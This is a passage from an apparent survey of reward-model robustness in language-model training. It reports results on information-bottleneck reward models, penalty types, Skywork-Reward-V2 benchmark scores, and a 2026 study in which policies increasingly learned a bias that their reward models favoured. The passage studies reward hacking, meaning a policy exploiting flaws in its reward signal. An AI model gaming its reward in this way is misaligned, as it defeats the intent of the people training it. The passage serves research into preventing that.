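Miao and colleagues' experiments allow a partial answer, because they tested the bottleneck reward model with and without the distance penalty. On helpfulness, the Llama 2 policy with the penalty beat the one without it in 28.2% of comparisons and lost 24.2%, a small difference compared with the bottleneck's lead over the standard reward model. On harmlessness, it won 39.2% and lost 16.3%. The bottleneck thus accounted for most of the gain in helpfulness, while the penalty noticeably improved harmlessness.

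The type of penalty also mattered. With the same bottleneck, the policy with the distance penalty beat one with an ordinary KL penalty by 57.0% to 13.0% on helpfulness, but by only 30.0% to 24.2% on harmlessness.

Better data can improve accuracy more than a moderate increase in size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports average scores on seven benchmarks for reward models trained on preference data that people and language models curated together. Among the models built on Qwen3, the average rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.7, and a version whose name refers to 40 million comparisons averaged 88.6. That version scored higher overall than an ensemble of all the strong language models that helped label the data. These benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed answers, not resistance to exploitation by a policy.

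Combining or simplifying reward models can't help much if the preference for a flaw is in the data itself. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested the information bottleneck, weight averaging and a third robust design, RRM, in a setting where all three scored answers with an unwanted bias above answers without it. In reinforcement learning, the share of biased answers rose with every method, but much faster with weight averaging than with the other two. This fits the theory that weight averaging increases the relative influence of features that every run learns. With best-of-n, drawing more samples increased both the policy's win rate and its share of biased answers, at nearly the same pace for all three reward models.
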